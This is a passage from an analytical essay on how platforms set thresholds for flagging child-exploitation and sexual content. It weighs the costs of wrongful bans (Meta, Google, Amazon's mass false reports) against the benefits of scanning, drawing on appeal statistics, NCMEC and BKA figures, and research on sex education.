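How often this happens depends mostly on how easily people find the advice elsewhere. Suppose the charity's picture would have reached 100,000 women, ten of whom have a lump they would check only after seeing such advice. If nine in ten of them soon come across similar advice, the removal delays one diagnosis. If 999 in 1,000 do, 100 such removals delay one diagnosis on average. A gay teenager who can't ask his parents or the family doctor about HIV probably has fewer alternatives, so removing such advice may do him more harm, though this is a plausible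 inference rather than a measured effect. Even a small chance of a late diagnosis should count toward the average harm of a wrong flag, just as the small chance that a miss leads to further abuse should count toward the average harm of a miss.

### The 2025 bans for child exploitation

Someone who is banned from an account can lose their customers, photographs and contact with friends at once. The BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police* reported on a wave of Facebook and Instagram bans in 2025, many of them under Meta's rule against child sexual exploitation. Tens of thousands of people had complained of wrongful bans, and more than 500 of them contacted the BBC.

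A ban can cause serious losses even without the stigma of an abuse accusation. Instagram closed the account of a Dutch dress shop for breaking its "account integrity" rules, and the owner lost more than 5,000 followers and some of her clients. Facebook banned a British man with advanced lung cancer under its cybersecurity rules, which cut him off for 12 days from the patient groups he called his "lifeline".

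The accusation adds fear and shame. A 21-year-old Texan who hoped to become a lawyer for children lost her account for just over two weeks. She suspected the reason was a picture of herself and a friend of the same age in bikini tops, but Meta never told her which post it had flagged. Felicia Chalikias, who ran a tanning business in Canada, told CTV News that she had lost half her clients since Meta banned her under the same rule, although no child had ever appeared on her accounts.

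A former teacher in London, whom the BBC calls Ryan, went through the appeals process without getting a settled answer. Instagram banned him in May for child exploitation. The BBC understands that a human moderator checked the case in June and agreed with the ban. At the end of July, Instagram apologised and said he had done nothing wrong. Hours after the BBC asked Meta about him, Instagram banned him again and Facebook banned him for the first time. Facebook restored his account two days later, but Instagram did not. He told the BBC he was afraid the police would come to his door.

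Meta admitted in June 2025 that it had wrongly banned some Facebook groups, but denied a wider problem. It did not comment on the individual cases, though it frequently reversed bans after the BBC raised them. These reversals are good evidence that many of those bans were mistakes. A wish to avoid bad publicity is a less convincing explanation when the charge is child exploitation, because restoring a real abuser's account would embarrass Meta far more than a story about a wrongful ban. The reversals can't reliably show how often Meta makes such mistakes, since journalists choose the cases that look most unjust.

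Meta's *Our Work to Fight Child Exploitation on Our Apps* (2026) states that the company automatically removed more than 4 million accounts in 2025 for potentially suspicious activity related to children. If 1% of those removals were mistakes, Meta wrongly closed more than 40,000 accounts. If 0.1% were, it wrongly closed more than 4,000. Meta could therefore be right that its system is highly accurate even if thousands of innocent people have lost their accounts.

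The complaints did not stop in 2025. A great-grandmother in Massachusetts told Boston 25 News' *‘More than devastating’* that she suspected a photograph of her with her first great-grandchild had triggered the flag. A restaurant owner in the same report suspected a video of her staff that she had captioned "love these kids". CBS News' *Some Maryland Instagram, Facebook users say Meta A.I. wrongly flags accounts* reports that Meta told a Maryland girl in her last year of high school that she couldn't request another review, and that another young woman got her account back, with an apology, after a television station intervened. In October 2026, *Metas Willkür unterworfen* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) was still reporting bans that Meta hadn't clearly explained.

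### A father's medical photographs

In February 2021 a father in San Francisco, whom the New York Times identified only as Mark, photographed his toddler's genitals so that a doctor could examine them. His phone uploaded the pictures to Google, which classified them as CSAM and reported him to NCMEC. Google closed his account two days after the upload, according to PhoneArena's *Man cleared by cops after taking medical photo of his kid*.

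The police obtained search warrants for everything in Mark's account, including his messages, photographs, internet searches and location history. Slashdot, quoting the Times' 2022 report, says that the investigator tried to contact Mark, but his phone number and email address, which Google had supplied, didn't work. Mark learned of the investigation from a letter in December, after the police had concluded that no crime had occurred.

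The Independent's *Google accused of sparking 10-month probe into innocent father* describes an investigation lasting nearly ten months. EFF says the police quickly cleared both the father and another in Houston, whom Google had reported over similar pictures. The dates alone can't show which is right, because the ten months run from the account's closure to the letter, and the police may have reached their conclusion much earlier.

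Mark sent Google the police's findings, but the company refused to restore his account. Gizmodo reports that he lost his emails, his contacts and the records of his son's first years. A Google spokesperson defended the decision, saying the company follows American law in defining CSAM. If that is the standard, a police finding that no crime occurred should have been strong evidence that the flag was wrong. Google kept the ban even though the probability of a crime, which had justified it, was now much lower.

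An investigation can be harmful even if it ends well. The police looked at the evidence and didn't charge Mark, who was innocent, so supporters of strict filtering can fairly say that the system worked where it mattered most. But the police had already obtained warrants for his private messages, and Lawshe, the Verizon customer whose pictures a contractor reported, was arrested. These two fathers' cases don't show how often such reports are wrong, but there are so many reports that even rare mistakes would affect many people. According to Meta, Facebook, Instagram and Threads sent more than 2.6 million to NCMEC in the last quarter of 2025. If one in 1,000 was mistaken, that would be about 2,600 mistaken reports.

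### How often appeals succeed

Users in the EU can appeal to the platform or to an out-of-court body such as Appeals Centre Europe, which is free for users. The centre asks the platform for the disputed content and decides whether the platform followed its own rules. If the platform doesn't supply the content within 30 days, the centre may decide in the user's favour by default.

The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) covers appeals of every kind, while Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) reports adult nudity separately from other subjects.

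| Type of appeal | Number | Decided for the user |
|---|---|---|
| To the platforms themselves, first two years | 165 million | 30% |
| To out-of-court bodies, first half of 2025 | Over 1,800 | 52% of closed cases |
| To Appeals Centre Europe, removals for adult nudity or sexual activity, year to March 2026 | 229 | 48% |
| To Appeals Centre Europe, account suspensions, year to March 2026 | Under 150 | 35% |

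The figures for Appeals Centre Europe cover only cases where it saw the content. Of its 10,285 decisions that year, 7,378 were defaults. Adding those would raise the share decided for users to 88%, but a default shows only that the platform didn't supply the content. The centre's previous report gave 57% for adult nudity, but the fall to 48% isn't clear evidence of improvement because the two reports cover some of the same months.

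The process barely works for suspended accounts. Users sent the centre more than 5,000 eligible complaints, and by the end of March it had been able to review fewer than 150. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of over 4,600 cases. When a platform doesn't supply the content, the user gets no real review, and it is sometimes unclear whether the platform can't find the content or won't share it.

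People accused of child exploitation have even fewer options. Appeals Centre Europe doesn't accept disputes about CSAM, and Meta's Oversight Board has no authority to hear users' appeals against account bans. Meta can refer a ban to the Board, and first did so in a case about threats against a journalist. More than 750 people commented, many to say that Meta had wrongly banned them for child exploitation, according to the Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026). The Board upheld the ban but found that Meta had overlooked the threats until the journalist complained to employees she knew. Knowing someone at Meta can therefore help to correct a missed violation as well as a wrong flag.

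*Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reports that software may also decide a user's appeal within Meta. A second check by the same model on the same picture adds little, because it will probably make the same mistake. Ryan's case suggests that human review doesn't always correct the mistake either.

### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

People are more likely to appeal a removal when they think they are in the right, so mistakes make up a larger share of appealed removals than of all removals. The centre's figures therefore don't show that platforms are mistaken about half the time when they remove nudity.

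Suppose Instagram removes 1.7 million items for nudity and 10% of the removals, or 170,000, are wrong. The 10% is Meta's estimate for its removals in general, and the rate for nudity may differ. Suppose also that one in ten wrongly flagged users appeals, compared with one in 100 of those who broke the rules. Instagram then receives 17,000 justified appeals and 15,300 unjustified ones. If it decides every appeal correctly, it reverses 53% of them, even though only 10% of its removals were wrong.

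Appeals Centre Europe's other results show the same effect. Across all subjects, it disagreed with 52% of the removals it reviewed and with 63% of the decisions to leave reported content up. People bring the centre the decisions that look worst, so these figures overstate how often platforms are wrong overall. If they were overall error rates, platforms would do better by reversing every decision, which is hardly believable.

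A platform can also have a low reversal rate without being accurate, since users may have given up on justified appeals or reviewers may have wrongly rejected them. Even when the reversal rate is high, most mistakes may go uncorrected. In the Instagram example, 153,000 of the 170,000 wrong removals remain in place because nobody appealed.

The share of all wrong flags that the company corrects matters more for the claim that they are reversible. In the earlier example of a permanent wrong flag that cost 10 units, correcting nine in ten within a day lowered the average cost to 1.9, but correcting one in ten would lower it only to 9.1. If a miss costs 1,000 units, the right threshold is about 0.2% with the better appeals process and 0.9% with the worse one. A company that justifies a low threshold by pointing to its appeals process should therefore publish how many wrong flags it corrects and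 how quickly. To estimate the share it corrects, it would have to check a random sample of flags that nobody appealed.

### Blackstone's ratio

Criminal courts weigh errors the other way. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Taken as a ratio, this makes a wrongful conviction ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal. If a miss is a tenth as bad as a wrong flag, the threshold formula gives 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 91%. Courts don't calculate guilt this way, but the ratio reflects why they demand strong proof. The state is about to do something terrible to the defendant, and it is responsible for that wrong if the defendant is innocent.

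The same reasoning has little force when a company hides a photograph, but more when it permanently closes someone's account, accuses them of sexually exploiting a child and reports them to the authorities, especially if they need the account for work. That person suffers some of the harms that make a conviction serious, including disgrace and lost income, without seeing the evidence or getting a hearing.

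The obvious reply is that a private ban is less serious than a conviction. Meta can't imprison anyone or give them a criminal record, and someone it bans can still use other services. A school may suspend a teacher on a suspicion that would never convince a jury, because leaving a possible abuser among children is too dangerous. Keeping an abuser's account open can likewise give them access to victims. Companies also have a reason not to tell users exactly which picture a filter flagged, since real abusers could use that information to avoid detection.

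The reply is right that Blackstone's ratio is too demanding. Applying it to bans would treat one wrongful ban as ten times as bad as leaving an abuser's account open, which almost nobody believes. But a ban can be much less serious than a conviction and still far more serious than a removed post. Suppose that missing an abuser is as bad as 1,000 wrongly removed posts, and a wrongful permanent ban for child exploitation is as bad as 200. The threshold for a ban is then 200/1,200, or about 17%. A company that treated a wrongful ban as no worse than a wrongly removed post would set it at 0.1%.

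Criminal law also allows action on less than proof, but mostly through temporary measures. In the United States, the police can search a home or arrest a suspect on probable cause, and a court can later reject the case. The school's decision is similar if the teacher returns when an inquiry clears them. Both comparisons support suspending an account quickly while someone investigates, but not closing it permanently on the same evidence.

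Meta told the Oversight Board that it doesn't temporarily suspend Instagram accounts for breaking its rules. It can block them from broadcasting live, a feature available only to accounts with more than 1,000 followers, or disable them permanently. One offence can be enough for permanent disabling if the violation is among the gravest, such as posting child sexual exploitation content. The Board suggested that a long but time-limited suspension may sometimes be fairer, and called for detailed reasons and human review of difficult cases. If a temporary suspension protected children equally well during the review and harmed an innocent user by 10 units instead of 200, Meta could suspend an account once the probability of guilt reached about 1%, and wait for stronger evidence before banning it permanently.

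## Whether flagging more protects children

Closing an innocent person's account would be easier to accept if lower thresholds reliably made children safer. That assumption is built into the threshold formula, which counts every prohibited item a filter flags as harm prevented. But a flag prevents harm only if somebody then deletes the image, finds the child or stops the abuser, and a company can flag many items without any of that happening.

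### Amazon's million wrong reports

Amazon collects pictures and videos from the public web to train AI models. Before training, it compares them with digital fingerprints of known CSAM. Amazon (2026) gave its results for 2025 in an April 2026 letter to Senator Charles Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee. It had found 1,098,047 possible matches, removed them from the data and reported all of them to NCMEC. People later checked the matches and confirmed 4,376 as CSAM. They judged the other 1,093,671 (99.60%) to be false positives, and Amazon retracted those reports.

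Fingerprint matching usually allows for small differences, so that a resized copy of an abuse image still matches. Allowing larger differences also makes more unrelated pictures match. Amazon deliberately chose a loose setting. A spokesperson quoted in The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026) said the company used "an over-inclusive threshold for scanning", which produced many false positives.

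The filter wrongly flagged only a small share of harmless items, but 99.60% of its flags were wrong because confirmed CSAM was so rare. Amazon's transparency report puts the number of items scanned in the "billions". If it was two billion, the filter wrongly flagged about one harmless item in 1,800, and confirmed CSAM made up about one item in 460,000.

Amazon made about 250 wrong reports for each correct one. That is better than reporting nothing if missing a known abuse image is more than 250 times as bad as making a wrong report. Many people would accept that ratio, and some would accept one far higher.

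But 250 wrong reports per catch is an average, and the ratio must have been higher among the loosest matches. Suppose, for illustration, that a stricter setting would have produced 100,000 reports and caught 4,000 of the 4,376 images. The looser setting would then have added 376 catches and 997,671 wrong reports, or about 2,650 wrong reports for each extra catch. Amazon hasn't published the figures needed to calculate the real number.

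### Deleting a picture and reporting it

Comparing Amazon's reports with no reports at all also makes Amazon look better than it should, because the company had better options. It could have deleted every match and had people check the matches before reporting any. At ten seconds each, checking 1.1 million items takes about 3,050 hours, which is less than two full-time reviewers work in a year. Amazon did the review anyway, after sending the reports.

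Amazon already knew how to review matches before reporting them. Its photo storage service, Amazon Photos, has people verify matches, and in 2025 it reported 21,437 images from 3,069 accounts. That is nearly five times as many confirmed images as the training-data scan found, from about a fiftieth as many reports. The two filters' accuracy can't be compared directly, because customers' private uploads differ from the public web.

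Deleting an image and reporting one also have very different consequences. A model trained on billions of pictures is almost unaffected if a million harmless ones are missing, so a very low threshold for deletion is easy to defend. Deletion also keeps abuse images out of the model, which is the scan's main purpose. A report, however, takes time from people who could be working on another case.

These reports brought hardly any benefit to set against that cost. NCMEC told Grassley that none of the 1.1 million was actionable, because Amazon supplied no information about a suspect or a location. According to *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* (Pfefferkorn, 2026), NCMEC said the reports also didn't include the file or its fingerprint. The 4,376 correct reports were as useless to the police as the wrong ones. A high cost ratio can't justify a report that prevents no harm even when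 it is right. The correct reports became useful only after the review, when Amazon gave NCMEC the web addresses it had for the confirmed images so that NCMEC could try to get the images taken down.

Amazon may have been cautious because it feared the penalties for failing to report. But other companies also scanned their training data, and NCMEC told Bloomberg that these companies sent only a handful of reports, with enough detail to act on. By August 2026, Amazon had people checking matches from the public web before it reported them.

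The wrong reports also misled the public about the problem. NCMEC's reporting form has a single "Generative AI" box, and Amazon ticked it for material found in training data. In the first half of 2025, Amazon filed 380,000 of the 485,000 reports with that box ticked. The New York Times reported a flood of AI-generated abuse images, and the press release for a Senate bill cited the article. Amazon later said none of its reports involved AI-generated material. Pfefferkorn at first took them all to be real, known abuse images, as Amazon's statement implied, but the later review showed that hardly any were. Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* (2026) notes that she and her colleagues at Stanford had predicted this kind of over-reporting.

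The case is evidence about whether over-flagging works, but not about whether it is fair. None of these errors affected sexual minorities in particular. The pictures came from the public web, and no wrong match led to a closed account or a removed post.

### When investigators have too many reports

The threshold formula assumes that each wrong flag has a fixed cost. That assumption fails once the people who handle the flags run out of time, because a wrong flag can then keep them from handling a correct one.

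Suppose a police unit can open 1,000 reports a month. A strict filter sends it 1,000, of which 100 concern real abuse, and the unit finds all 100. A looser filter sends 5,000, of which 120 are real. If officers can't tell which reports to open first, they reach a fifth of them and find about 24 real cases, 76% fewer than before, even though the filter caught 20% more. If each report comes with a reliable score, however, officers can start with the same 1,000 as before and still find the original 100 cases. The harm from over-flagging therefore depends on how well someone sorts the reports as well as on how many arrive.

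Amazon's reports probably did less damage than one would expect from their number, because they came from a separate account and NCMEC could recognise them as a group. Reports that look like ordinary ones are harder to set aside.

The CyberTipline received 21.3 million reports in 2025, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* (2026). NCMEC escalated more than 53,000 of them, about one in 400, because they were urgent or involved a child in imminent danger. More than 10% of the technology industry's reports contained too little information to show where the offence had happened. NCMEC described the problems company by company in a letter to Grassley in March 2026. The table combines two Senate Judiciary Committee summaries of the correspondence, *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026) and *Grassley's Big Tech Investigation Yields Child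 Safety Results* (2026).

| Company | Reports in 2025 | Problem | Change by August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 3.6 million | Routinely reported content unrelated to child exploitation | Far fewer such reports |
| Snapchat | 752,000 | Police called over 80% of the reports they gave feedback on inactionable | More chat history and context |
| Discord | 490,000 | Adult content and gore; no account details with chat logs | Less unrelated content, more account details |
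| xAI | 135,000 | Over 90% originally inactionable | Sent past reports again with user details |
| Grindr | 111,000 | Only 4% had any location information | Location included more often |

Only some of these problems come from over-flagging. TikTok and Discord sent material that had nothing to do with child abuse, which a stricter filter or a quick human check could have stopped. xAI and Grindr left out details that police needed, so even a perfect filter would have produced useless reports. The figure for Snapchat may be too high, because officers have more reason to give feedback on a report that wasted their time.

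NCMEC wrote in August 2026 that companies were sending "more actionable" reports, five months after it had criticised all of them. But the announcement came from Grassley's committee, which credited his investigation, and it included no figures for how many more reports had led police to a suspect or a child.

Meta (2026) disputed parts of NCMEC's account, including one about Meta's model for identifying children who claim to be adults. When Meta reported such a user as a possible victim, police often couldn't get a warrant because the report didn't explain why Meta thought an apparent adult was a child. Meta has since added explanations and at least 30 messages of conversation to text-based reports. A correct flag may therefore achieve nothing if the company can't show a judge the reasons for it.

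Meta also described a case in which better sorting reduced the number of reports sent to police without Meta having to flag less. It had agreed with NCMEC that reports of sexualised conversations without aggravating factors would not go directly to the American police task forces for crimes against children. By Meta's account, a coding error at NCMEC sent them there anyway, and fixing it cut the number of reports the task forces received about matters other than CSAM by about 45%. Meta did not say how many of the diverted reports concerned a child who needed help.

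The CyberTipline received 36.2 million reports in 2023 and 20.5 million in 2024. The total seems to have fallen largely because Meta stopped sending near-duplicates. NCMEC's Souras told Congress that from March 2024 Meta could bundle reports about the same viral item. Neither total measures abuse, and NCMEC's *Data Insights* warns against using report counts as a proxy for the number of abused children.

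### What German police do with the reports

US companies send NCMEC reports about users worldwide, and NCMEC passes them to police in each country. Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA, 2025) received 205,728 of these reports in 2024 and classed 106,353 of them, or 52%, as relevant under German criminal law.

Critics of scanning emphasise the other 48%. Those reports took the BKA's time and may have exposed innocent people's private pictures to the police. But they weren't all mistakes, because material can break American law or a company's rules without being a crime in Germany.

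The same figures can also support scanning. The BKA received slightly less than one irrelevant report for each relevant one, compared with Amazon's 250 wrong reports for each correct one. Anyone who thinks that missing a crime against a child is at least as bad as sending the police an irrelevant report should prefer these reports to none. The number of relevant reports also rose from 89,336 in 2023, according to a Bundestag parliamentary paper (2025). The members of parliament who asked the question in that paper wrote that a considerable share of solved cases already depended on such reports.

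A relevant report doesn't always become a case. heise online's *Sexual abuse* reports that Holger Münch, the head of the BKA, said the agency had forwarded cases to state authorities about 16,000 times. That is one for every 13 reports, though a single case may combine several. He also said that 75% of leads identify a suspect, and that he would expect 95% if internet providers had to keep three months of records showing who used which IP address. This would reduce everyone's privacy somewhat, but if he is right, police could find many more suspects without any company lowering its threshold for flagging.

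### Children found because of a report

In February 2026 the CyberTipline received a report containing images of the sexual abuse of an infant boy. Staca Shehan, a vice president of NCMEC, told a Senate subcommittee that NCMEC's analysts judged the images to be newly made and used data embedded in the files to find a possible address in Louisiana (*Testimony of Staca Shehan*, 2026). State investigators identified the boy and arrested the offender within five hours of NCMEC's referral. Shehan did not say whether software or a person first spotted the images.

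Even a tip that is only about viewing abuse images can lead police to a child who is being abused. Sergeant Ray Ormond, a former member of a police task force in Utah, said in Fox 13's *Utah received more than 11,000 child sex abuse tips in 2025* (2026) that his team had found people who were both viewing and making such images, and had rescued victims from those people's homes. A filter that matches only known images can therefore uncover abuse that nobody knew about. Ormond gave no numbers and did not tie the rescues to particular tips, so his account shows that this happens but not how often.

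NCMEC's work with police has helped identify more than 36,000 children in abuse images. Filters don't account for all of these identifications, because much of the material NCMEC studies comes from devices that police seized from offenders.

Finding known images can help victims even if it leads to no arrest. Shehan testified that NCMEC had seen images of one girl, abused between the ages of five and nine, more than 1.4 million times in material seized from offenders. Survivors suffer when such images keep circulating, and some offenders use them to track down and harass the person shown, so each copy that a filter stops reduces the harm a little.

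Automatic matching also saves investigators time. Only 48% of the 29.4 million images that companies sent NCMEC in 2025 were unique. Once analysts have labelled an image, software recognises later copies, so the analysts can concentrate on images they haven't seen, which may show a child who is still being abused.

The case for a low threshold is strongest for new images. Fingerprint matching can't recognise a picture that nobody has catalogued, so finding the first images of a child's abuse takes a person or a classifier that estimates what a picture shows. Such classifiers make mistakes, but a correct flag may be worth far more than another match with an old image. Suppose that one in 10,000 of a classifier's doubtful flags leads to a child whose abuse is continuing, and that a reviewer needs two minutes for each flag. Finding that child would take about 333 hours of review, which almost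 anyone would think worthwhile. This reasoning supports a low threshold for review, but not for closing accounts or reporting their owners.

### What happens when scanning stops

Changes in EU law have created something close to an experiment. EU privacy rules stopped platforms from voluntarily scanning for CSAM in December 2020, until a temporary exemption took effect the following year. Reports about EU countries fell by about 58% in the meantime, according to NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights* (2026). The exemption lapsed on 3 April 2026, barring voluntary scanning again.

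The fall in reports is good evidence that users' complaints can't replace scanning. If the lost reports were as likely to concern a crime as those the BKA received in 2024, the ban removed about 30 crime-related reports for every 100 reports the EU used to get. This estimate is rough because the German share may not hold for other countries or years.

It is harder to say how many children the lost reports would have protected. Breyer's *Chat control evaluation report* quotes the European Commission's 2025 evaluation of the exemption, which found that "available data are insufficient" to judge whether scanning was proportionate. Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against scanning, adds that the Commission could not connect scanning with convictions. Scanning may still have led to convictions, but without the data both sides are guessing at the benefit, which is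 half of what the formula requires.

The European figures and the rescues also compare scanning with no scanning, whereas over-flagging is a choice of a lower threshold over a higher one. The Louisiana images may have been so explicit that any sensible filter would have flagged them. To show that a low threshold protects children, a company would need to trace successful investigations back to the original scores and count how many began with an item that a higher threshold would have let through. If OpenAI's estimate for its new classifier is right, a company could flag fewer items without catching fewer cases.

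### Lawful sexual and health material

Evidence about abuse images can't settle whether platforms should restrict lawful pornography, sex education or pictures of breast checks. Removing an abuse image protects the child it shows, but removing lawful material can protect children only by keeping them from seeing it. For that to work, the restriction must reduce what children see, and the material they would have seen must be harmful.

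Filters may reduce exposure less than parents hope. Andrew Przybylski and Victoria Nash's *Internet Filtering and Adolescent Exposure to Online Sexual Material* (2018) used survey data from European teenagers and their caregivers, and found that home filters made little practical difference to whether the teenagers had come across sexual material. Teenagers have other devices and friends with phones, so a filter in one place may only change where they see it. A platform's filter works differently from a home filter, and could still prevent accidental exposure on that platform.

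Some evidence suggests that exposure is harmful, but it is hard to interpret. In 2016, Jochen Peter and Patti Valkenburg reviewed twenty years of research on adolescents and pornography. Teenagers who used it tended to have more permissive sexual attitudes and more stereotyped beliefs about men and women, but the research could not establish that pornography was the cause. These findings give some support for keeping pornography from minors, but none for hiding an anatomical drawing.

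Over-flagging sex education could put children at greater risk. A 2015 Cochrane review by Kerryn Walsh and colleagues combined 24 trials of school programmes that teach children about sexual abuse. Pupils who took part knew more about abuse and were better at protecting themselves in staged tests, such as when a stranger asked them to leave with him. Weaker evidence suggested that more of them told someone about abuse. The trials did not establish whether fewer children were later abused, and they tested classroom lessons, which may work better than a post a teenager sees while scrolling.

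Victims have to recognise abuse before they can report it. More than 5,700 of the reports NCMEC received in 2025 came directly from victims, over twice as many as the year before. It also received an average of 137 reports a day of financial sextortion, in which offenders persuade a victim, often a teenage boy, to send a nude picture and then demand money. NCMEC knows of at least three dozen boys in the United States who took their own lives after becoming victims. A post that explains this scheme has to mention nude pictures, so a filter could easily mistake it for sexual content.

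When a post might be advice for abused teenagers, wrongly flagging it can do more harm to children than missing a prohibited post, which reverses the usual assumption. Suppose that showing a teenager a prohibited sexual post does one unit of harm on average, and that depriving an abused teenager of advice that would have led them to tell someone does 10,000. If one in 5,000 of the teenagers who would see the advice is in that position, a wrong flag does an average of two units of harm per viewer, twice as much as a miss. A platform that counts only children's safety would then remove such a post only if the probability that it is prohibited is above 67%.
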